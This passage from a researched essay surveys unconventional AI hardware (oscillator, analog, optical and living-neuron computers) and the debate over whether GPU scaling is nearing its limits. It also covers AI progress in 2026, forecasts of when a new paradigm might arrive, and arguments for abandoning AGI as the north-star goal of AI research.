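All of this happened in software. *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (Deutscher, 2026) describes six versions with 1,024 to 16,384 simulated oscillators. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* gives their scores on a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones. On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 set, the score improved from 11.01 with 1,024 oscillators to 8.76 with 4,096.

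The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* described these images as comparable to those of established generators such as Stable Diffusion. The company claimed less, saying that Un-0 matched early versions of today's leading methods and that conventional generators still produced better images with fewer parameters. Two months later, *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) reported a score more than two points better with the same number of simulated oscillators. That model's oscillators can all have the same natural speed, which should make them easier to build. Such quick progress suggests that researchers have only begun to explore these models.

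By late October 2026 Unconventional AI had made its first test chip and had nearly finished a second. Rao told Reuters that the company had expected to spend three years on research, but AI tools had sped up the work (CNA, *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*). The company was buying NeuReality to gain about 40 people with experience making finished chips. Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel’s NeuReality* puts the price at $150–200 million.

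Neither report gives measurements from the test chips, so the company's promised thousandfold energy saving is still a target. Reaching it would require moving almost the entire job to the new hardware. If the decoder and other digital steps accounted for 1% of the original energy use, the total could fall by at most a factor of 100.

| System | What ran | Task | Energy saving | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
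| Normal's eight-cell board | Built circuit with added noise | Inverting small matrices | None shown | None |
| CN101 | Built digital chip | First tests | 1,000-fold (target) | Not given |
| X0 | Built chip | Drawing random samples | "Orders of magnitude" | Conventional methods |
| Extropic and MIT's image model | Simulation | Tiny pictures of clothing | 10,000-fold (estimate) | Image generators on a GPU |
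| Z1T | Estimate for Z1 | Running a transformer-like model | Over 100-fold (estimate) | Nvidia H100 |
| Un-0 | Simulation | Small photographs | 1,000-fold (target) | Conventional chips |

### Analog computing inside memory

Thermodynamic computing is the newest of these approaches. Analog in-memory computing has produced more complete chips. It stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, meaning how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, the current is the voltage times the conductance, and currents on a shared wire add together. If inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts pass through cells of 3 and 5 microsiemens, the wire carries

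0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1 microamps.

The wire has calculated a weighted sum without moving the weights to a processor.

NeuRRAM, which Weier Wan and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2022, has about three million such cells. In hardware tests, it correctly classified 99% of handwritten digits and 85.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs, about as well as software with 4-bit weights. It was roughly twice as energy-efficient as earlier chips of the same type, but this does not show how its efficiency compares with a GPU's.

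The main obstacle is converting analog results into digital numbers, which can use more energy than the multiplication. The cells are also noisy, and their conductance drifts. Wan and colleagues compensated for some of these errors by loading one layer of a neural network onto the chip, measuring its actual output and retraining the later layers on that output. This works well, but the retrained network is partly fitted to the flaws of one chip.

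Other analog circuits solve equations by settling into a stable state, like a thermodynamic computer without the noise. The Chinese company Anatrix says its AX100 chip solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds. According to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip*, experiments on two AI models reduced the computation needed to update their parameters by 92% and 56%. These savings apply to one step of training, and the article doesn't give the equation's size.

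### Optical processors

In many optical processors, the brightness of a light beam represents an input, and a component that dims the beam represents a weight. Letting half the beam through multiplies its brightness by 0.5. Detectors convert several beams into currents, which add together. Light can do this very quickly and with little loss.

The American company Lightmatter published one of the strongest results in 2025, in *Nature*. Its processor ran standard image and language networks, and a program that played Atari games, with accuracy close to that of ordinary digital hardware. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power, or about 0.84 trillion per second per watt. An H100 can reach about 1.4 trillion per second per watt with 16-bit numbers. The comparison is rough because the two use different number formats, but it doesn't suggest a large energy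 saving.

Conversion is again the main obstacle, because memory holds data electronically and the processor has to turn numbers into light and back for every layer. Applying a nonlinear function is also difficult, because light beams normally pass through one another unchanged. Lightmatter's main products now use light to carry data between chips, which avoids most of these problems.

### Living neurons

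Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs used a grid of electrodes to connect about 800,000 living neurons, human or mouse, to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses signaled the ball's position to the neurons, and their activity moved the paddle. The team called the system DishBrain and published the experiment in 2022.

To train the neurons to play Pong, the team rewarded each hit with a short, predictable signal and followed each miss with several seconds of random stimulation. The method followed a neuroscience theory that brains act to make their inputs more predictable. Within five minutes the neurons began to return the ball more often than control cultures did, though their rallies remained short. In a follow-up study, the cultures improved more than three standard learning algorithms did with the same small amount of play, but a computer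 can play millions of games in a day.

The company began selling a version called the CL1 in 2025 for about $35,000. It keeps human neurons alive for up to six months by pumping in nutrients and removing waste. A rack of 30 uses 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts per unit. At the human brain's average power per neuron, 800,000 neurons would need about 0.0002 watts, so nearly all of the power goes to the electronics and life support. The biggest obstacle is the neurons' short life, because when a culture dies, the next one has to learn everything from scratch.

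### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of AlexNet, based a general proposal on this weakness in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). He called ordinary software immortal because the same program or weights can run on any suitable computer, so they survive when one breaks. This requires every computer to follow instructions exactly, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of power.

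Hinton suggested building cheap analog computers that each differ slightly, and letting each one learn to use its own physical properties. The learned weights would be useless on any other machine and would be lost when the original failed. Hinton called this "mortal computation" and thought it might be the only way to run a trillion-weight network on a few watts.

Backpropagation suits such hardware poorly because it needs an accurate description of what each circuit does. Hinton's alternative trains each layer separately, so nothing has to pass backwards through the network. The training rule adjusts a layer's weights to raise the sum of its squared outputs for real data and lower it for fake data. In Hinton's tests, the method matched backpropagation on handwritten digits but made somewhat more errors on small photographs.

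A mortal computer can still transfer knowledge to another through distillation, which trains the second machine to give the same answers as the first. If the first machine rates a picture as 90% likely to be a cat, 9% a dog and 1% a car, the second learns the correct label and a little about how cats resemble dogs. But it copies only the behavior it is shown, and only approximately.

In 2023 Hinton argued that this slow copying gives digital systems a decisive advantage. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a model, train each on different data, and combine the changes to their weights so that every copy gains what the others learned. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, one exchange can involve 16 trillion bits, compared with perhaps 100 bits in a sentence.

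Most of those 16 trillion bits are probably redundant, but being able to share weights is still an advantage. It counts less against a chip such as CN101, because digital chips can share weights even when they imitate a noisy process. Analog machines may also be consistent enough to share weights with a little correction. A hearing aid may never need to share weights, so mortal computation could suit small devices long before it suits large models.

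### The three questions

No thermodynamic computer has yet beaten a good digital one on work that people would pay for. Analog and optical chips can run real neural networks, but the best measurements do not show them clearly outperforming a modern GPU on the same task. DishBrain, a living-neuron computer, is mainly useful for studying neurons.

These machines come with new theories of computation, at least in outline. Thermodynamic computing meets the earlier requirement for a way to turn the function a user wants into a machine. For any suitable set of linear equations Ax = b, the engineer copies A and b into the circuit and averages the readings. *Thermodynamic AI and the fluctuation frontier* (2023) proposes a broader framework, with a basic random unit, operations on it and ways to correct errors. The ideas behind pbits are older, since Hinton helped invent similar networks in the 1980s.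 Mortal computation challenges the more basic assumption that a program is separate from the machine running it, but so far it is a proposal with one experimental learning rule.

The companies have mostly kept the existing measures of progress. Extropic reports a scaling law for its transformer-like models and describes itself as "in the foothills of thermodynamic general intelligence". Normal Computing's chief executive thinks the company's approach could define the scaling laws of the coming decades. In *The 80-Year Bet* (Rao and Bornstein, 2025), Unconventional AI's founder discusses what the physics of causality might mean for AGI.

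Hinton took superintelligence more seriously after working on mortal computation, his idea for running AI on analog hardware. He saw how much analog systems would lose by giving up exact copies, and concluded that digital AI might soon surpass people. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about that danger.

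## The dispute over whether scaling is near its physical limits

The case for a new kind of computer would be much stronger if GPUs had stopped improving. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks they nearly have. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he predicts that scaling has one or two years left, and concludes that AGI will never arrive and that superintelligence is a fantasy. Dettmers developed widely used methods for running large models in little memory, so his view of the hardware carries some weight. A week later, Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI, replied that AI systems still waste most of their computing power.

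### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers starts with data movement, because a computer has to bring pieces of information together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed to combine information, but he says the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. For example, a processor's large caches (stores of recently used data) are slower than its small ones, although both use the same technology, because the data is further away. Memory now takes up most of a chip's area. Dettmers thinks engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but that it would be useless because no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

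A rough calculation supports him. With memory that delivers 7 terabytes a second, such a chip would have to perform

10¹⁹ / (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 million operations

for every byte it fetched. A one-byte weight takes part in only two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The chip would therefore have to process about 700,000 tokens together to stay busy, which is far more than a chatbot company could usually gather on one chip.

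Dettmers sees a similar limit in biology. He argues that if human brains were any larger, a pregnant woman could not absorb enough energy to feed both her own brain and her baby's. The comparison is weak because digestion doesn't limit a data center's energy supply. A brain uses about 20 watts, while the largest AI data centers use nearly a gigawatt, about 50 million times as much. Brains pack their computation far more tightly than chips. As a doctoral student, Dettmers wrote on a forum that silicon built that densely would overheat, and that manufacturers could barely stack a few layers of memory reliably.

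His next premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources. In physics, each step beyond current theory requires a more expensive experiment, and experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have mostly ruled theories out. New ideas in a mature field also tend to refine old ones, so each adds less. Scaling laws fit this pattern because each tenfold increase in computation lowers a model's loss by a similar small percentage.

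But whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it, a problem that also affects AGI percentages. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. According to its dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while training computation has grown fivefold a year. That looks like linear progress from exponential resources. Models without step-by-step reasoning, however, gained only 6 points a year. Since training computation grew fivefold a year in both cases, each extra point took about 31% more computation before reasoning models appeared and 12% more afterwards, though reasoning models also use more computation when they answer. A good idea can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed for progress, even if the amount needed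 keeps rising exponentially.

The premise that matters most for new hardware is that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, Dettmers argues, manufacturers have relied on features that they can add only once:

- 16-bit numbers, followed by 8-bit and 4-bit ones
- Tensor Cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication
- high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor
- circuits that move blocks of data around the chip

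Halving the precision of numbers roughly doubles how many operations a chip can do, but four halvings reduce a 16-bit number to a single bit. Dettmers thinks 4-bit numbers are effectively the limit, and that going lower means giving up speed to save memory or the reverse. He expected improvements in how companies connect GPUs within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

From these premises, he concluded in December 2025 that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years". While GPUs improved exponentially, they offset the exponential cost of scaling, so companies could get linear gains for roughly linear costs. He argues that because GPUs no longer improve, costs must now grow exponentially, and companies will soon be unable to pay them.

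He also thinks AGI must include physical work, which he calls the largest sector of the economy. Yet he expects robots to have a limited effect because data from the physical world is expensive to collect, factories already have specialized machines, and the remaining tasks, such as folding laundry, are not worth much. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if physical work is the largest sector and people still do most of it, much of it must be worth automating. Dirk Bruere, a reader quoted in *Comments on: Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), gave the example of caring for elderly people and people with dementia.

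Dettmers's last premise is that an AI that redesigns itself would still need more and more resources to keep improving, as everyone else does. He thinks transformers, GPUs and the software for serving large models are already close to the best possible, so a superintelligence could fill gaps in what AI can do but could not start a runaway process of self-improvement. He adds that it would not speed up the development and manufacture of better memory, but gives no real argument for this. Engineers develop memory through design and testing, and a very capable AI could plausibly help with both.

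Dettmers expects progress to come from diffusion, the spread of useful AI through the economy, rather than from a new computing platform. He contrasts the American race for the best model with what he sees as China's approach of measuring progress by how widely people use AI and how much it helps them. Adopting that approach would displace AGI as the measure of progress without any new hardware. Bruere complained that the essay ignores memristors and other analog hardware.

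### What better utilization would buy

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes Fu's reply. Large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. When companies run finished models for users, the figure is often below 10%. Fu thinks better software, designed together with the hardware, could recover much of the rest.

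Raising utilization in training from 20% to 60% would give

60% / 20% = 3

times as much useful computation from the same chips. A company that needed 300,000 GPUs could manage with 100,000. At $26,000 each, Epoch AI's estimate for an H100 in 2025, it would save $5.2 billion.

For overall progress, the gain is smaller than it sounds. If training computation grows fivefold a year, a threefold gain is worth

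ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.68 years,

or about eight months of growth. Even perfect utilization would give only a fivefold gain, worth one year. Better utilization is therefore a one-off improvement of the kind that Dettmers says is running out. A target of 60% is also ambitious. Meta reported 38–43% for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, and newer models that use only some of their weights for each token have to move more data for each operation.

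Fu's second source of gains is training with 4-bit numbers, which could double the number of operations compared with 8-bit training. Combined with 60% utilization, this would give a sixfold gain, or about 13 months of growth. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro already came with a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights. But using 4-bit weights in a finished model is easier than training with them, because training depends on many small changes.

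He also argued that the models of late 2025 lagged behind the available hardware. Companies had trained them on older chips, and the results of training on clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had yet to be seen. This was his most useful point for predicting 2026, since it implied that models would keep improving even if no better chip ever appeared.

The two men largely disagree about why so much of the arithmetic goes unused. Take the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model that generates 100 tokens a second for a single user, the most its memory allows. It performs

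2 × 70 billion × 100 = 14 trillion operations a second.

On a chip capable of 4,000 trillion operations per second, that is about 0.35% utilization. Serving 20 users together could raise it to 7%. Fu sees unused capacity in such figures, while Dettmers would point out that the memory is already working at its limit. Software can help by batching more work or moving less data, but it cannot close the whole gap. Utilization figures alone therefore do not show how much improvement is still possible.

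Dettmers and Fu agree on more than their titles suggest. According to the summary of their debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both concluded that AI's impact really comes from how useful it is and how widely it spreads. Fu thought AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, the small, difficult programs that control how a chip does its work. Dettmers said people who don't use agents will be left behind.

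### Whether GPUs have stopped improving

Epoch AI's data contradict the claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores the same as one that performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so halving the precision does not by itself raise a chip's score. On this measure, the performance that an average dollar bought grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%.

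Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well. That makes it roughly 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of about 49% a year over nine years. Some of that gain came from Tensor Cores, which Dettmers would count as a one-off. But Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores in 2017, and the P100 already had 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory, so several of the one-off features came before the supposed peak.

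Earlier data also show gains at a fixed precision. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found that 16-bit performance rose by 36% a year and 32-bit performance by a similar amount. More transistors, better manufacturing and specialized designs contributed, and new number formats brought further gains.

Dettmers has two good replies. First, growth has been uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the next generation may not bring a similar gain. Second, Epoch AI measures peak arithmetic, which Dettmers says is useless without enough memory. His concern about memory is well founded. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors, as the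 bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, rather than the supply of processors themselves.

Measurements of real work are therefore more useful, and so far they have not supported him. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. The gain may have come from memory, software or better connections between chips, and some of it will be hard to repeat. But it fits Fu's claim that companies had left a lot of capacity unused.

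Dettmers's own laboratory has since found a use for fewer than 4 bits. In *dlab Open Source Week* (September 2026), he describes a model with 35 billion weights that runs on Apple hardware at 1.5 bits per weight and 450 tokens a second. Its weights take up

35 billion × 1.5 / 8 ≈ 6.6 billion bytes,

compared with 70 billion at 16 bits each. The same software fits a model with 125 billion weights onto an ordinary 24-gigabyte graphics card. This does not contradict his essay outright, because he had allowed that lower precision could save memory at the expense of arithmetic. But when one person runs a model at home, the memory is usually the bottleneck and the chip has arithmetic to spare, so the exchange is a very good one.

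### How long companies can afford to scale

Dettmers's history of costs is also too simple. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a leading model has been rising 3.5-fold a year, so companies were already paying exponentially more while their chips improved. The remaining growth in training computation is

5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.4 times a year,

which is close to the yearly improvement in chips. If chips stopped improving tomorrow but spending kept its pace, training computation would still grow 3.5-fold a year.

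Spending cannot keep growing at that pace for long, however. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $43 billion in three years and $150 billion in four. Investment in AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI warns that the top laboratories may soon use so much of the world's supply of computing power that their share can no longer grow faster than the supply itself. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate at which training computation has grown.

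Companies have made up some of the difference by training for longer, but this cannot continue indefinitely either. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and could last a year by about 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2036. Runs much longer than that are unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer and companies' hardware kept growing at the same rate, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

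The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, an increase of 2.5 times that would take more than a year. This suggests that the largest sites are growing more slowly than training runs have. The size of a single site is not a firm limit, however, because a company can train one model across several sites.

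The industry as a whole also benefited from advantages that it cannot use again. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Factories were already making nearly 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and could switch to AI chips. Huge amounts of digital text were also available for training.

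Epoch AI nevertheless expects current trends to continue through 2030. Dettmers is probably right that today's rate of scaling will end fairly soon, but money and chip supply look like more immediate limits than a halt in GPU improvement. His date also looks too early, because a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, and companies are already building the ones they will use in 2028.

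### The results of 2026

In his essay, Dettmers defended an earlier suggestion that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, after which AI would show no meaningful improvement. But AI did improve meaningfully over the following year.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

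Progress in mathematics was even faster. When FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared it saturated. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. Understanding AI reported that the proof was 17 million lines long, written for the proof checker Lean, and that the Lean community certified it the next day.

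These results refute the suggested plateau. They also count against Dettmers's argument that most things in an established field have already been thought, so researchers can only make minor refinements or break the rules to little effect. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and the proof was neither a minor refinement nor an inconsequential break with the rules.

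The claim that linear progress needs exponential resources holds up better. A score on the Remote Labor Index can rise 16-fold in 13 months without a sudden jump in ability, because if many projects are just beyond an agent's reach, a moderate improvement lets it complete many of them. If training computation followed its trend, it grew nearly sixfold in the same period, so resources were still growing exponentially. Better training methods also contributed, and none of the three results separates their effect from that of more computation.

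His forecast of one or two more years of scaling runs until December 2027. Success in 2026 makes an early end to scaling less likely, but a company can get excellent results in the last year before it runs out of money or chips.

The results don't test Dettmers's claim that moving data takes a lot of resources, because nobody can tell from a proof how efficiently the chips ran. They also don't measure the ability to do physical work, since the Remote Labor Index includes only jobs that people can do remotely, and proving theorems involves no physical work. A system that scored 100% on both tests could therefore still fall far short of AGI as Dettmers defines it, though people who define AGI as cognitive ability would see the same scores as a large step towards it.

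The evidence on self-improvement is more mixed. Dettmers himself now says that with agents, research that once took a year takes weeks or even days. His laboratory produced the fast 1.5-bit model by having an agent work alone on improving the kernels in the laboratory's software for Apple computers. In another experiment, he asked an agent to choose and study a problem in bioinformatics, a field he knows little about. Within two hours it had beaten the best existing simple method and found faults in the data researchers use for testing, though it did not beat the best result overall.

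These examples weaken his claim that AI can do little to improve AI, as does METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. But they are compatible with his claim that runaway self-improvement is impossible, because a laboratory could double its speed once and then have to wait for more chips. In *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?* (January 2026), Dettmers similarly argues that even an agent capable of every task cannot do them all at once, so someone has to decide how to use a limited number of GPUs.

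Even the measure Dettmers prefers is changing rapidly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Dettmers thinks the spread of AI depends more on adoption than on capability, but the models became much better at mathematics over those four months, so capability probably mattered a great deal.

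### How soon another paradigm might arrive

The blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common view that AGI is far away if Dettmers is right that transformers cannot reach it. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), he accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how large the change would have to be. Yann LeCun expects AGI to keep deep learning but drop language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander therefore estimates the wait for an advance as large as the transformer, and for one as large as deep learning.

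He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. He applies it to the gap between two advances. Suppose that *a* years have passed since the last advance, and that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap.

1. If a fraction u of the gap has passed, the whole gap lasts a/u years, and a/u − a years remain.
2. The next advance arrives within t years if a/u − a ≤ t, which means that u ≥ a/(a + t).
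3. Since u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of this is

1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t).

The chance reaches 25% when t = a/3 and 50% when t = a. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so an equally large advance has a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within about five years and a 50% chance within 16. People who expect language models to reach AGI often give dates just as close, so he thinks the need for a new paradigm is little reason to relax.

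The calculation is correct, but it rests on very little information. It assumes that another advance will come, and the possible waits are so spread out that their average is infinite. It also estimates only when the next large advance will arrive, so the wait for AGI would be longer if AGI needed two such advances or a different one. Alexander treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI can now help with the research. Dettmers would answer that good ideas also become harder to find.

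Alexander's list of landmarks contains nothing between 1967 and 2010. Someone who applied the formula in 1977 would have put an even chance on an advance by 1987, 23 years before the next one on the list. The formula also gave a 23% chance that the wait would last until at least 2010, so the outcome was not very surprising. But the length of the gap depends on the list, which leaves out AlexNet's forerunners of 1989.

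Alexander does not apply the formula to hardware, but it works in the same way. If the last change of platform was the move to GPUs in 2012, 14 years have passed. Another change as large would have a 25% chance of arriving within 4.7 years and an even chance by 2040. Other starting dates give very different answers:

| Last change of platform | Years passed by 2026 | Chance of another within 5 years | 25% chance within |
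|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's computer design, 1945 | 81 | 6% | 27 years |
| Nvidia's CUDA, which opened GPUs to general programming, 2007 | 19 | 21% | 6.3 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 26% | 4.7 years |
| Google's announcement of its TPU, 2016 | 10 | 33% | 3.3 years |

The choice of row depends on the kind of change being considered. A new chip for matrix multiplication would resemble the TPU. A thermodynamic computer that abandoned exact digital arithmetic would be a much larger change, perhaps larger than any since 1945. The top row is therefore the best comparison for the machines that most interest supporters of a new paradigm, and it gives a 6% chance within five years. This estimate depends mostly on which row is chosen, and that judgement is not visible in the calculation.

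### Why laboratories might wait for scaling to stall

Alexander also argues that leading laboratories have little reason to risk their money on something else while larger language models keep producing better results. If scaling stalled, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying the many alternatives already proposed. Once one worked, scaling would continue from about where it had stopped. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. He therefore thinks the best way to predict AI progress is to extend the present trend, even if language models never reach AGI.

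Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, does not seem willing to wait. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes him as betting that someone will find a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. A company can look for a better design while the current one still works, so this need not be an admission that scaling has failed, as Marcus treats it. Alexander's argument is more convincing on how much a company will spend on the search.

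Continual learning is an example. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that a laboratory gains little from a model that keeps learning on the job if it will release a better one in a few months. Each customer's copy would learn different things, and the customer would have to start again with every new release. Continual learning might become attractive only when releases slowed down. Another reader, following Steven Byrnes, replied that a system might have to be built for continual learning from the start, in which case laboratories could not simply add it later.

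The argument is much weaker for hardware. A laboratory can test a new algorithm on its existing GPUs within days, but switching to a new kind of chip would take years. So if scaling stalled, laboratories would first try ideas that suited the GPUs they already owned, and the hardware lottery would favor those ideas again.

The cause of the stall would matter too. If language models stopped improving much with extra computation, a better algorithm could solve the problem on the same machines. If moving data became the limit, as Dettmers predicts, an algorithm could help only by moving less of it, and chips that keep memory beside the processor would have their best chance. The makers of these chips would still need a working product by then, since a laboratory that wanted to recover within months could not wait for a prototype.

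## Proposals to stop measuring progress by AGI

Several people have proposed that AI researchers stop measuring progress by distance from AGI, mostly for reasons unrelated to hardware. If their arguments persuade researchers, the measure could change without a new kind of computer. Otherwise, whatever kept the arguments from succeeding would probably also keep new hardware from changing the measure.

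### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They describe six traps that lead researchers to choose poor goals and argue that AGI makes each one worse, though all six exist without it.

1. Illusion of consensus: people share a word and assume they share a goal. News articles and marketing often treat AGI as a settled idea, although researchers disagree about what it would look like.
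2. Supercharging bad science: a vague goal makes it hard to tell what an experiment tested. One team took a model's ability to link objects to their visual context as evidence of "imagination", a word that implies a human faculty.
3. Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a choice about what is worth wanting as purely technical. The paper's example is universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's formula.
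4. Goal lottery: a goal wins through incentives, circumstances or luck, without enough merit to justify it. Many researchers chase top benchmark scores because high scores bring money and reputation.
5. Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but an algorithm that should work in any environment has none.
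6. Normalized exclusion: the people AI affects, and experts in other fields, get little say in its goals. The profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on is an example, since two companies chose it for themselves.

The paper shows that these problems are real, but not how much the focus on AGI adds to them. Image researchers were competing for top scores on ImageNet long before most of them talked about AGI, and they would probably have continued without the term.

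### The goal lottery

In Hooker's hardware lottery, a method wins because it suits the available chips. The goal lottery extends this idea from methods to aims.

Suppose a research team can spend a year either raising a model's score on a famous benchmark by three points or halving the mistakes in software that writes up doctors' notes. The benchmark work will bring press coverage and job offers, even if the higher score means little because some of the questions leaked into the training data. If most teams choose the benchmark, the field will seem to have agreed on a goal that few of its members would have picked on merit.

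Blili-Hamelin and colleagues put OpenAI's economic definition of AGI in the same category, because it reduces scientific and social questions to what the market pays for. They also cite the decades when researchers neglected neural networks while the industry committed fully to expert systems.

Researchers can roughly test for a hardware lottery by comparing two methods at the same number of arithmetic operations. No such test exists for goals, because judging whether a goal deserved to be adopted requires a prior view of what AI is for, and people disagree about that. A goal can also be good even if it was adopted for bad reasons.

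The idea does help explain AGI's success, though. Scaling laws helped people estimate what AGI would cost and when it would arrive, and nobody could draw a similar curve for reducing medical mistakes. GPUs therefore gave AGI an advantage with funders that had little to do with whether it was the best goal. Another platform could favour a different goal in the same way if it gave people a number that improved predictably with spending. This is probably the most plausible way new hardware could make claim (c) true.

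### Better goals or a better definition

The paper recommends that researchers state highly specific goals, so that others can judge whether those goals are worthwhile. It also recommends that the field pursue many goals in many ways, which could mean spreading computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI. Its third recommendation is that more people help choose the goals, including users, experts in other disciplines and the workers who label training data.

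An obvious objection is that AGI just needs a better definition. *Levels of AGI*, for example, separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out an improved version of AGI that avoids the traps, but they give three reasons for dropping it anyway:

- People often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals.
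- The words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype, however carefully researchers use them.
- If the field does need a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

The first reason looks weaker than it did in 2025, because the AI Futures Project combines specific milestones with a single goal. The third replaces a vague goal with a vaguer one. GPT-5 fell short of the standard in *A Definition of AGI*, but almost any product benefits somebody. The paper that gives these reasons answers that researchers already know how to check whether a technology meets people's needs. They can do this for a particular hospital tool, but adding up the benefits across the whole field would be much harder.

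The point about hype is better, and James O'Sullivan takes it further in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema. O'Sullivan argues that the framing serves the people building the technology. If superintelligence is seen as inevitable and dangerous, the argument goes, they can present themselves as the only ones able to handle it, while surveillance, biased algorithms and poorly paid data work get less attention.

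AI companies may profit from fear of AI, which is a good reason to be suspicious of their statements but doesn't show that the statements are false. Some people with no stake in the industry are also worried. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the risk that AI poses to humanity. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) answers the charge of industry hype by saying that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing. The mathematician Terence Tao supported the letter but was not eligible to sign it because he had worked with AI companies.

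### AI as normal technology

The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world enormously, rather than to a new species. They would judge AI by how people adopt it and what effects follow. They are expanding the essay into a book for 2027, and they defend their view against common misreadings in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

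Their main argument is that better AI has to pass through many bottlenecks before it changes much. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 20 are work that AI can do and 80 are approvals, negotiations and physical tests. An AI that does its share ten times as fast shortens the project to

80 + 20 / 10 = 82 days.

An infinitely fast AI would shorten it to 80 days. The second system might be far closer to superintelligence, but the customer would save only two more days.

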